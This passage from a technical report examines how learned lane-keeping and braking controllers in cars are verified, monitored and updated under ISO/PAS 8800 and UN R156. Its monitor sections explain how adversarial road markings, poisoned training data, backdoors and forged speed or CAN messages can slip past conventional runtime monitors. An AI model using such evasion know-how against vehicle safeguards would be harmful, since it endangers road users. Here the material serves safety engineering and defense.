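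Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. The competition included networks that sort small pictures into ten categories. One, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, classified about 83.5 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 66 percent of pictures its answer was provably correct under any such change. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified only about 57 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and its answer was provably correct under any change of that size for 35 percent. A carmaker would be unlikely to accept this trade-off for lane detection.

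On the main set of benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer. The organisers can easily check a counterexample, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. On one benchmark with small vision transformers, ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its claims may all be correct, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that another program can check.

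### Braking and steering

The 2026 benchmark closest to braking was on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, proving 34 and refuting 16, but two other tools each refuted 17, so each must have contradicted at least one of its proofs. The organisers penalised no one, probably because their rules accept a counterexample if the network's output comes within 0.0001 of violating the property. They had not yet obtained a description of the networks and properties, so it is unclear how closely the benchmark resembles a production system.

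The nearest equivalent for steering was a controller that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its developers placed a second network in front of the controller to avoid describing all possible images. This network generates an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs, one fewer than an ACAS Xu network. Nine tools solved all 60 queries. They proved that the output stayed close to a simple linear formula in 59 queries and disproved it in one.

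The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but a real camera may record something the generator cannot produce, such as a shadow, a wet surface or a patch that somebody has stuck to the ground.

### Robustness, region properties and safe driving

The word "verified" can refer to claims of very different strength, and a carmaker or authority has to know which one a result supports.

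Local robustness concerns one input. For a given image x, every altered image x′ whose pixels differ by at most ε must give nearly the same output:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x′, θ) − f(x, θ)| ≤ d

For a lane-keeping model, d might be ten centimetres of lane offset. Most of the image queries in the competition are of this type, although they concern labels rather than distances. The result applies to only one picture, and the car records another a thirtieth of a second later. If the model was wrong about the original picture, robustness means that its output for similar pictures will be close to the same wrong answer. A small ε also does not cover a road patch that changes a few pixels by a large amount.

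Even for ACAS Xu, robustness varied with the input. Katz and colleagues examined five arbitrary points of one network. At one point, they found that changing each input by no more than 0.05 could alter the network's advice, while at another they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in each input would.

A region property covers a whole set of inputs X and requires the output to lie in a permitted set A:

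x in X implies f(x, θ) in A

The ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft directly ahead is a property over an input set. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also distinguishes such properties from robustness to small changes. For a camera, the hard part is specifying the input set X, because it consists of pixel values rather than distances and speeds.

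The closed loop is safe if the car never reaches a dangerous position, even as its own movements change what the camera records. A correct region property does not guarantee this. For example, the two-unit controller provably never steers away from the middle of the lane. But suppose, with exaggerated numbers, that the steering reacts so slowly that a correction of 1 moves the car three metres before the next measurement. A car one metre left of the middle then ends up two metres right of it.

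A closed-loop proof needs a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as the network. Tools can handle this for small systems. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 80 queries about whether a learned controller keeps a simplified drone stable, proving 68 and refuting 12. A small network approximated the drone's physics, so the result depends on how accurate that approximation is. Katz and colleagues did not claim closed-loop safety for ACAS Xu, and left it to later work to show that an aircraft following the system's advice avoids a collision.

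For a road car, the model would have to include tyres, road surfaces, other drivers and everything the camera might see. None of the results here uses a model nearly that complete for a production lane-keeping system.

### Are conventional programs any better?

A defender of learned controllers can reply that nobody proves large conventional programs correct either. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at the higher integrity levels but does not require it, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that ordinary software has an error rate too. A conventional program can also have an enormous number of cases, since 300 independent if-statements create 2³⁰⁰ possible paths. By these standards, the ACAS Xu networks are better verified than most of the code in a car, at least for their ten properties.

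The reply is right that the absence of a complete proof should not disqualify a learned controller. But ISO 26262 can do without proof because it relies on many other methods, most of which need a specification or code that a person can understand. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many methods would remain usable without these, giving more weight to those the standard recommends most strongly. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods become unusable. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the model, almost all the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A lane-detection model lacks a complete specification and is also hard to interpret. Salay and Czarnecki based their estimates on their own judgement of each method and on an edition of the standard that the 2018 version has replaced.

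The main remaining difference is that engineers can check a conventional program in pieces. Someone wrote each of the 300 if-statements for a reason, and a reviewer can compare that reason with a requirement without considering the other 299. A single unit in a lane-detection model has no requirement of its own, and its effect depends on all the other units, so the carmaker has to examine the model as a whole. Where the carmaker cannot prove enough about the model, it has to limit how the rest of the car uses the output.

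## ISO/PAS 8800 and conventional monitors around a learned model

A carmaker that cannot prove enough about a learned controller can still collect weaker evidence and put conventional software between the model and the motor. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out how to collect such evidence and argue from it.

### Requirements, data and an argument

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI, so a manufacturer has to decide where those parts begin and end. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, treats setting these boundaries as an early step. In a lane-keeping function with learned perception, the steering code would stay under ISO 26262, and ISO/PAS 8800 would apply to the model that outputs the lane offset.

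The developer then writes safety requirements for the model. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), these come from sources such as the function's requirements, a definition of the inputs the model has to handle, and weaknesses found in use. An invented example might be that the lane offset error must never exceed 20 centimetres for more than half a second on marked motorways, by day and night, at up to 130 km/h. A tester can measure whether the model meets this requirement.

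The training and test data have their own requirements. The developer analyses how a dataset could make the model unsafe, specifies what the dataset must contain, and then builds, checks and maintains it. For the lane offset, the developer could require a minimum number of images of roadworks and of wet roads at night, and have a second person check a sample of the labels.

Testers examine the model alone and then as part of the system, in simulation and on real hardware. They assess properties including robustness, predictability and generalisation.

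The results go into an assurance argument, which connects each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A million test images might support the claim that the offset error stays within 20 centimetres, but only if they resemble the roads where people will drive, which also needs evidence. ISO chose this approach because it considered detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk impossible, given how much the uses of AI vary and how quickly the technology changes. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer collects data from the road and periodically re-evaluates the argument.

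*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been converted into targets for the AI component, which it considers false for Level 3 systems. Without that conversion, an argument can be complete in form and still start from an arbitrary number. In the example, somebody would have to justify the 20 centimetres and the half second. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the existing solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles, including for the hazard of late steering commands. That criticism is relevant to vision-language-action models, which are large and have to produce outputs many times a second.

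### Deliberate attacks in ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, as published by BSI, the British standards body, covers unsafe behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors". It does not list deliberate attacks, and no clause or annex heading mentions attacks or security. The introduction explains how the document relates to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and three other publications, but does not include ISO/SAE 21434 among them. It therefore lacks the explicit referral of attacks to the cybersecurity standard that a reader would expect there, and the manufacturer has to connect the safety and cybersecurity analyses itself.

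Safety and cybersecurity overlap because an altered road marking can exploit a weakness that ISO/PAS 8800 calls an output insufficiency. Robustness tests may find the weakness. But a model that misreads one marking in ten million could meet a strict error-rate target, and an attacker who finds that marking can paint it wherever they choose.

Checks on the data have a similar weakness. Suppose 500 of a million training images are poisoned and a reviewer inspects 1,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains no poisoned images is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. The same review would be adequate to tell whether 5 percent of the labels are wrong.

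Guidance on attacks against AI is being developed separately. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems in general, as under development. ISO/PAS 8800 is due for revision, and on 7 October 2026 ISO registered the first part of a successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Its scope covers unsafe behaviour "due to AI errors" and again does not mention attacks.

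UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is more direct. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it lists adversarial vulnerability and non-determinism (different outputs from the same input) among the problems of neural networks and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. Developers present this justification in a safety case, so they would have to explain why adversarial inputs do not make the vehicle unacceptably dangerous. However, UL 4600 sets no maximum success rate for such attacks, and it is not intended for the supervised systems now on sale.

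### From the proposed command to the steering motor

Neither document turns the model into something a reviewer can read. A monitor is useful because it does not need to understand the model. The idea predates learned driving: *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which engineers have since developed for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for cars with three parts, a doer, a checker and a fallback. For steering, it could work like this:

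1. The learned controller proposes an angle for the front wheels.
2. The monitor, a short conventional program, reads the car's speed and calculates the lateral acceleration that the angle would cause.
3. It compares the result with a fixed limit, and the angle with the previous one.
4. If both are acceptable, it passes the command on unchanged.
5. If not, it rejects the command, and a fallback takes over, such as a simpler controller that slows the car while alerting the driver.

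At moderate angles, the lateral acceleration is approximately

a = v² tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and L the distance between the axles. For a car with L = 2.8 metres at 100 km/h, an angle of 0.4 degrees gives 1.9 m/s² and passes a limit of 3 m/s². An angle of 1 degree gives 4.8 m/s², so the monitor rejects it.

A conventional monitor restores the enumerability assumption at the boundary to the actuator. The camera image has millions of numbers, but the monitor receives only an angle, the previous angle and a speed. An engineer can list the ways a steering command can violate its limits: it can be too large, change too abruptly, arrive too late or not arrive at all.

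The verifiability assumption holds there too. A tester can submit commands that would cause 2.9 and 3.1 m/s² and check that only the smaller one passes. A short proof can cover every possible command, and it is far easier than a proof about the network that produces the commands. If the speed value is correct and nothing bypasses the monitor, no command above the limit reaches the motor, whether a sticker, a backdoor or a bad training run caused it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) similarly argues for treating a runtime monitor as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262.

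openpilot, the open-source driver-assistance system, has a published design of this type. *Safety*, a page by its developer comma.ai, gives two main requirements: the driver must be able to retake control immediately by braking or pressing cancel, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The developers enforce strict coding rules for the safety-relevant parts. A separate device between the driving software and the car's CAN bus checks outgoing commands.

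At openpilot's steering limit, the car moves one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, which corresponds to a constant acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². Drivers take much longer to react, 2.5 seconds on average. The limit gives them more time than an unrestricted steering motor would, but it does not guarantee that they can keep the car in its lane.

Larger companies use the general approach too. NVIDIA says its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA drives with an end-to-end AI system while a conventional safety system runs in parallel. The announcement is evidence that the design has reached production, but not of how well it works, because it gives no limits, false-alarm rates or results under attack.

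### One metre in two seconds

An attacker does not need to exceed the limit. Suppose a false lane line causes an unwanted lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s² on a straight road. The monitor allows up to 3 m/s², so it passes every command. If the car starts with no sideways movement, its displacement after t seconds is

y = ½ a t²

After two seconds, this is ½ × 0.5 × 4, or 1 metre, which is enough to take a typical car out of its lane even though the monitor has worked as specified.

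A lower limit would help on a straight road but not in a bend. To keep the displacement below one metre during a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the limit would have to be 0.32 m/s². But at 100 km/h a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres requires 0.77 m/s², so the monitor would reject the correct steering and the car would run wide. A monitor that checks only the size of a command can't distinguish correct steering in a bend from dangerous steering on a straight road.

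A stricter check therefore needs information about the scene.

| Check | Information it needs | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral acceleration below 3 m/s² | Steering angle, speed | A violent swerve | A slow drift out of the lane |
| Steering angle changes gradually | Current and previous angle | A sudden jerk | The same turn, made more slowly |
| Commands arrive on time | A clock | Blocked or late commands | Punctual but wrong commands |
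| Planned path stays in the lane | Position of the lane | A drift across the real line | A drift along a false line, if the check sees the same false line |
| Enough time before a collision | Distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | Braking too late | A crash, if the measured distance is false |

The program for either of the last two checks can be as short and as well tested as the others, but its inputs can make the check unreliable. If the lane position comes from the supervised model, the check compares the model with itself. If it comes from a second model that uses the same camera, an adversarial marking may fool both. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned checker needs the same kind of evidence as the learned controller it supervises.

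*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, points out that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission for a command and the fallback. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose the controller and the monitor each fail in one situation out of 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one situation out of a million. If the monitor fails in a tenth of the situations that defeat the controller, both fail in one out of 10,000, a hundred times as often. An attacker will look for inputs that defeat both, so failure rates from ordinary driving may greatly understate the risk.

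### Emergency braking with false distances

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the information matters. They ran openpilot in a driving simulator and attacked its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, its steering, or both. They inserted errors directly into the model's output, in sizes that earlier patch studies had reported, rather than showing it actual patches.

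The emergency brake divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the difference in speed to get the time to collision, and begins to brake when that time falls below a threshold. For example, if a car travelling at 50 mph is 20 metres behind one travelling at 30 mph, the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second. The time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the brake applies full force. At this range, the simulated attack adds 38 metres to the distance the brake receives. From this false distance, the braking logic correctly calculates 6.5 seconds and does not brake, because the threshold for even the gentlest stage of automatic braking is 5.9 seconds.

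The researchers compared several combinations of safeguards, running 120 simulations for each combination and type of attack. Without any safeguard, every attack ended in an accident. The command check used openpilot's limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for deceleration. The simulated driver reacted after 2.5 seconds.

| Safeguard | Accidents prevented, distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
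|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake with the attacked data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency brake with independent data | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver alone | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command check | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command check and brake with independent data | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |
| Learned monitor with correct data | 32.5% | 40.00% | 23.08% |

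Against the distance attack, an emergency brake with an independent sensor prevented every accident, while one without it failed to prevent about 81 percent of them. Even with the independent sensor, the brake hardly helped against the steering attack, because it does not check whether the car is in its lane. Where it did help, the car had usually been accelerating towards the vehicle in front, and stopping also kept it from leaving the lane. On an empty road, nothing would have triggered the brake.

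Adding the command check to the driver changed little when the researchers attacked only the distance or only the steering. This fits the calculation above because a limit on the size of a command does not stop a moderate error. The study did not test the command check alone.

The results for the combined attack are harder to interpret. The driver alone prevented 69.17 percent of accidents, but the driver and emergency braking together prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the brake overriding the driver, who might have steered back into the lane. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the driver and command check did even worse without any emergency brake, at 38.33 percent. Safeguards that help separately can interfere with each other, so the manufacturer has to test them together.

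The learned monitor in the last row predicted the pedal and steering commands it expected and took over when openpilot's commands differed too much from them for too long. Against the distance attack, it cut forward collisions to 1.67 percent of runs, but 65.83 percent of runs ended with the car out of its lane or in a side collision, compared with 17.5 percent without any safeguard. The monitor had correct sensor data throughout, so its own commands were at fault. A better model might do better, but the result shows the risk of using one learned controller as the fallback for another without testing it just as thoroughly.

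The percentages are specific to these scenarios and to simulated drivers that followed fixed rules. openpilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, 10 of them when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop, so some of the accidents under attack might have happened anyway. When the researchers reduced the road's grip to a quarter of its normal level to represent ice, the combination of the driver, the command check and the brake using the attacked data prevented only 18.33 percent of the steering accidents, down from 47.27 percent. A fixed acceleration limit also doesn't adjust for ice.

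### False alarms and forced fallbacks

The study measured missed hazards but not how often the emergency brake would intervene unnecessarily in normal driving. A monitor's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, because a monitor that rejected every command would never miss an attack. Ud din and Ahmed reported both rates, and their monitors raised alarms only slightly more often under attack than in normal driving. *EvoEye* (2026) tests monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving system without an attacker. It sets each monitor's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 or 5 percent before comparing how well the monitors detect hazards.

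Counting false alarms on real roads is difficult because an intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor brakes and nothing hits the car, braking may have prevented a crash or there may never have been any danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a solution in simulation, where researchers record a drive without the monitor and then replay it with the monitor on.

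A carmaker can reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait until a disagreement has lasted for some time, but the car keeps drifting during the wait. At a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², it drifts 6 centimetres in half a second, 25 centimetres in one second and 1 metre in two seconds. After one second, it is also moving sideways at 0.5 m/s, so it will drift further while the fallback corrects it.

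*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and should ideally intervene only when a perception error would lead to a hazard. Availability matters for security as well as comfort, because an attacker may want to trigger the fallback. To do so, they only have to make the controller and the monitor disagree, not steer the car into another lane. In the 2015 Jeep, for example, attackers could switch off collision prevention at will by sending contradictory messages.

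The damage this does depends on the fallback. Stopping in a live motorway lane risks a rear-end collision. If the fallback hands control back to the driver and the steering returns to straight ahead, a car travelling at 100 km/h in the 1,000-metre bend moves a metre towards the outside of its lane in about 1.6 seconds. The fallback therefore has to keep steering until the driver takes over. To do so, it needs the lane's position, which may come from the same source that caused the alarm.

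Manufacturers can make a forced fallback less useful to an attacker by having the car respond in stages, for example with a warning and a gradual reduction in speed before any stop. They should also treat repeated fallbacks at one location, or in many cars at once, as a possible attack. They can detect that pattern on the back-end server, but not easily from a single car.

### An intruder in the monitor

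Even the simple acceleration limit relies on one measurement, the car's speed. Lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so if an intruder feeds the monitor a speed of 50 km/h when the car is travelling at 100, the monitor underestimates the acceleration by a factor of four. It would allow an angle that demands 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide even on a dry road. The proof about the monitor's code does not cover this case, because it assumes that the speed is correct.

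Kaczmarek showed how to calculate a limit on the risk from a monitor with known rates of missed hazards and false alarms, but the calculation treats the monitor's errors as random. The later paper *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which studies learned controllers in mobile-phone networks, makes the general point that this assumption fails when an attacker corrupts the monitor's inputs. A monitor that misses one hazard in a hundred during tests may miss all of them during an attack. A car can compare its wheel speeds with satellite positioning or an acceleration sensor, so that an attacker has to falsify several sources consistently.

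An intruder could also change the monitor's program or raise its limit from 3 to 30. This is easy if the monitor runs on the driving computer and the intruder controls that computer, as the Tencent researchers did in 2019. It is better to run the monitor on a separate ECU with its own signed software. An attacker could still bypass the monitor by forging messages on the CAN bus between it and the steering motor. To protect against this, the manufacturer can put the monitor inside the steering ECU, or have the monitor add a cryptographic code to each command for the steering ECU to verify.

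openpilot shows that the owner can be a risk too, since anyone may modify open-source software. *Safety* requires modified versions that change the safety code to preserve the full set of safety tests and pass them. comma.ai bans those that do not comply from its servers, although this does not stop someone from running the modified software in a car.

If a monitor limits only the command, its proof covers every command the model could propose. The proof therefore remains valid when the manufacturer retrains the model, provided that the monitor and its connections stay the same. A check that relies on a learned perception model needs new tests whenever that model changes.

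## UN Regulation No. 156 and the updating of a learned controller

A carmaker that changes a learned model in cars already on the road has to follow UN Regulation No. 156 (R156), which covers software updates and is the companion to R155. R156 took effect on 22 January 2021. In the EU, it has applied to all new vehicle types since July 2024, according to the VCA. Since July 2026, it has also applied to new cars of older types if the manufacturer issues updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

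UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) defines software as "digital data and instruction". A model's weights are data, so a file of new weights counts as a software update even if the program that runs the model stays the same.

### The steps of an approved update

The manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes by which it prepares, checks, records and delivers updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. If it expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid, whereas under R155 the authority can withdraw them.

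For each update, the manufacturer has to do roughly the following:

1. Find out which other systems depend on the updated one, and check that the update suits the hardware and software of the target cars.
2. Assess whether the update affects an approved system, alters a function, or changes the vehicle so much that earlier test results no longer cover it.
3. Seek an extension of the approval or a new one if the changes require it.
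4. Verify and validate the update, and record that it passed.
5. Protect its authenticity and integrity on the way to the car.
6. Install it only when the car has enough power and is in a safe condition. If installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

The second step is the hardest for a learned controller because R156 does not define how much a retrained model's behaviour must change before a function counts as altered. The manufacturer makes this assessment itself. For example, a lane-keeping model that steers slightly differently in every bend still fits its description.

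The RXSWIN is an identification number for the software relevant to one type approval. UL Solutions, a certification company, explains that the number for steering software approved under UN Regulation No. 79 would start with "RX79", followed by an identifier for the version. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. If the car does not store it, the inspector can read the software versions instead.

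The original R156 let manufacturers choose whether to use RXSWINs, but the 01 series of amendments makes them mandatory. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper that interprets the amendments to mean that a manufacturer updating registered cars needs an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses in the process, except for systems it does not plan to update.

### Patching a program and retraining a model

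Suppose a telematics unit reserves 64 bytes of memory for a device name in an incoming message, but copies the name without checking its length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can use this to run their own code. The programmer fixes this by adding a line that rejects longer names.

A reviewer can compare the two versions and see that only this line is new. A tester sends names of 64 and 65 bytes, repeats the original attack and reruns the tests for every function that uses device names. The patch could still cause trouble, for example if an older phone sends a 70-byte name that used to work by luck, but the reviewer knows where in the program to look for such effects.

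Suppose an altered road marking causes a lane-keeping model to output an offset of half a metre when the car is in the middle of its lane. The developer collects pictures of the marking, labels them with the correct offset and trains the model further, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. This training changes weights that the model also uses for other scenes.

An invented model with two inputs and two weights shows the effect:

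y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here y is the lane offset in metres, w₁ is 0.3 and w₂ is 0.2. The altered marking produces the inputs (1, 1), so the model outputs 0.5 instead of 0. The smallest correction subtracts 0.25 from each weight, leaving 0.05 and −0.05, and the model now outputs 0 for these inputs. But for an ordinary scene with the inputs (1, 0), its output drops from the correct offset of 0.3 to 0.05.

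More generally, if x is the image that the developer corrects and e is the error, the smallest correction changes the output for another image x′ by

−e (x · x′) / (x · x)

where x · x′ is the sum of the products of matching inputs. The more the two images have in common, in this sense, the more a correction to one changes the output for the other. A deep network is not this simple, but its scenes share weights too.

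Developers reduce the problem by including old examples in the retraining. In the two-weight model, the weights 0.3 and −0.3 give the right answer for both scenes. But the examples don't include a third scene, with the inputs (0, 1). The model used to output the correct offset for that scene, 0.2, and now outputs −0.3, which is on the wrong side of the lane's centre.

### Regression evidence for the two repairs

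A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before. R156 requires "appropriate" processes for verifying and validating software, but it does not prescribe the tests. The two repairs call for different evidence:

| Evidence | Memory patch | Retrained driving model |
|---|---|---|
| The reported fault is gone | Repeat the attack and test names on either side of the limit | Show the marking at many distances and angles and in different light |
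| The same weakness is not elsewhere | Search the code for other unchecked copies | Search for new adversarial inputs against the new weights |
| Nothing else has become worse | Rerun tests of functions that use the changed code | Compare the old and new models on every test scene |
| The car still drives properly | Check that messages to other ECUs are unchanged | Repeat closed-loop tests in simulation and on a track |

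Comparing average error rates is not enough, because a retrained model can have a lower average and still fail in scenes the old model handled correctly. Suppose the old model fails in 1,000 of 100,000 test scenes and the new one in 900. The new model may have corrected 400 failures and introduced 300 new ones, which engineers call negative flips. If most of those 300 occur at roadworks at night, the carmaker should not release the model, despite its lower average error rate.

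Detecting rare regressions requires a very large test set. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it fails in fewer than one scene in a million, they need about three million scenes. A camera that takes thirty images a second records that many in about 28 hours, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so they are not independent tests. The calculation also applies only to scenes drawn from the same kind of driving as the tests, so it does not limit the failure rate on scenes that an attacker chooses.

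A carmaker can change the function while it retrains the model. If false markings mislead the model only where real lane lines are missing, a conventional rule could switch lane keeping off in those places. Engineers can test such a rule much as they test the memory patch. However, drivers lose lane keeping wherever the rule applies, and the car needs a reliable way to detect that real lines are missing.

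Monitoring after release could reveal regressions that the tests missed. But Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of driver assistance and automated driving systems in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### What a hash reveals about a model

For each RXSWIN, R156 requires a register of the relevant software versions and data for checking their integrity, such as hash values, which are short digests of the software. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. About half of those bits change whether one weight in the file changes or all of them do, so comparing two digests shows that the files differ but not by how much.

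It reveals even less about behaviour. In the two-unit steering controller described earlier, the second unit has a weight of −1. When the car is two metres from the lane's centre, changing that weight to −0.99 raises the steering correction from 1 to 1.01, which hardly matters. Changing it to −3 makes the car steer out of its lane. Both changes alter the digest, and only running or analysing the model can show which change is dangerous.

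The manufacturer can still use the register to find which cars have the faulty model and need repair, and to detect a file that does not belong on a car. After a crash, investigators can identify which weights the car was using and run the same model on the recorded images.

The RXSWIN is less precise than the hash, because the manufacturer only has to change it when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Two cars can therefore have the same RXSWIN but different weights. The register would show the difference, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked in September 2026 whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval are meant to have access to the register.

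### Learning in the field

The register would soon be out of date if a car adjusted its own weights as it drove. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a document, apparently from the UN working group on AI, regulated safety systems do not learn in this way. Retraining creates a new version, which must be validated, verified and assessed again and delivered through a controlled update under R156.

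The statement describes how such systems work and is not itself a legal prohibition. It is probably part of the working group's reference document, which was still a draft in September 2026.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations had already recommended in June 2024 that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). The text began as a draft resolution, but the working party GRVA renamed it a guidance document to reflect its level of maturity, and the World Forum adopted it as "considerations". It is not binding either, and a manufacturer and an authority could disagree about what "significantly" means for a retrained model.

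The binding duties are in R156 itself. They clearly apply when a manufacturer retrains a model and sends the new weights to its cars. It is less clear whether they apply to a car that learns by itself, because R156 defines an update as a "package" that upgrades software to a new version, and such a car would receive no package. But its weights would no longer match the registered hash, and its earlier test results might no longer apply. An authority would therefore have good grounds to object even without an explicit ban.

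### One update for the whole fleet

An attacker who can send a valid update may be able to change every car of a type. Annex 5 of R155 lists forged and manipulated updates as threats. R156 requires the manufacturer to protect the update before delivery begins and the delivery process itself, including the development of the delivery system.

Signatures on old versions of the controller remain valid, so an attacker could send a car an earlier version and restore a weakness that the manufacturer had fixed. The car can prevent this by rejecting any version older than the one installed.

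An attacker might also interrupt the installation of a repair so that the car returns to its previous, vulnerable version, which R156 allows after a failed update. For a serious weakness, the manufacturer could use R156's other permitted option, a safe state, and leave lane keeping off until the update succeeds.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose a retrained model has a regression that appears once in a million kilometres, and each car travels 40 kilometres a day. In a fleet of 500,000 cars, the regression would appear 20 times a day. If the manufacturer first updates 5,000 cars, it would appear about once every five days, which gives engineers time to notice the problem and stop the release. R156 requires manufacturers to identify the target cars, but it does not require them to release updates in stages. A staged release offers little protection against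 a backdoor, because the attacker can wait until the whole fleet has the model before using the trigger.

### Controllers that need a workshop visit

Some cars have the opposite problem, because their manufacturers cannot update the relevant ECU remotely. The eSync Alliance, an industry group that promotes a common system for remote updates, says that most carmakers designed their update systems around the entertainment screen and telematics unit. Specialist suppliers provide the brake, steering and driver-assistance controllers, each with its own way of receiving software. Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* reports the group's claim that workshops update many of these controllers only when the car is serviced, and that others never receive updates.

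The eSync Alliance benefits if carmakers believe this claim, and it gives no count of the affected controllers. The Jeep recall offers some independent support, since the repair changed the radio but not the brake and steering ECUs. But the recalled cars were built more than a decade ago. Tesla repaired flaws in its driving computer through software updates, and XPENG released its new driving model as part of a software version for its whole range. The claim is therefore probably truer of cars with many separate controllers than of those with a central driving computer.

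Even in a car with a central computer, the problem could affect the safeguards around the model. A monitor inside the steering ECU is harder for an intruder to bypass, but if that ECU can only be updated in a workshop, any correction to the monitor also requires a workshop visit. The carmaker might then be able to replace the learned controller overnight while an error in the monitor remained for months.

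### PerfektBlue and the delay before a patch reaches the car

Remote access does not guarantee a quick repair either. PerfektBlue is a set of four flaws in BlueSDK, a Bluetooth component made by OpenSynergy. *PerfektBlue Bluetooth Vulnerabilities* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that the security firm PCA Cyber Security showed an attacker could combine the flaws to run code on entertainment units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda, and that a fourth manufacturer was also affected. Some of the flaws were memory errors, like the one in the telematics example.

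A PerfektBlue attacker usually needs the user to accept a Bluetooth pairing and has to be nearby. Volkswagen put the range at 5 to 7 metres, according to Secure Blink. MalwareTips' *Millions of Cars Exposed to Remote Hacking via PerfektBlue Attack* notes that nobody had demonstrated getting from the entertainment unit to the steering. PerfektBlue is therefore better evidence of slow patching than of danger to driving functions.

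OpenSynergy learned of the flaws in May or June 2024, depending on the account, and supplied a fix in September. The fix then had to pass through the maker of the entertainment unit and the carmaker before it reached dealers. TechRadar's *Bluetooth security flaws could affect thousands of Mercedes, Volkswagen, Skoda cars* cites the researchers as saying that the carmakers had still not applied it when the flaws became public in July 2025. heise online's *PerfektBlue* reports that carmakers were due to distribute updates from around September 2024, so some cars may have received the fix earlier.

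Sometimes a known flaw gets no patch. VicOne's *From Pwn2Own Automotive* describes a serious Bluetooth flaw in the Alpine Halo9 entertainment unit that was not going to be patched because the existing software would stay in use.

Repairing a driving model bought from a supplier could take longer than the Bluetooth fix. After the supplier retrains the model, the carmaker has to test the new weights in each vehicle type, because the camera may sit at a different height or angle. Any distilled version needs a separate repair. A company that develops both the car and the model has fewer handovers but still has to run the tests.

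Approval can add a further delay once a car is registered. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, called for harmonised national laws to allow updates relevant to type approval after registration. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposals before the UN experts in September 2026 would let manufacturers seek separate approvals for software in registered cars and in new cars. They would also clarify that a manufacturer can still extend the approval of a model it no longer builds. This matters for a learned controller because researchers may find a new adversarial input years after production ends.

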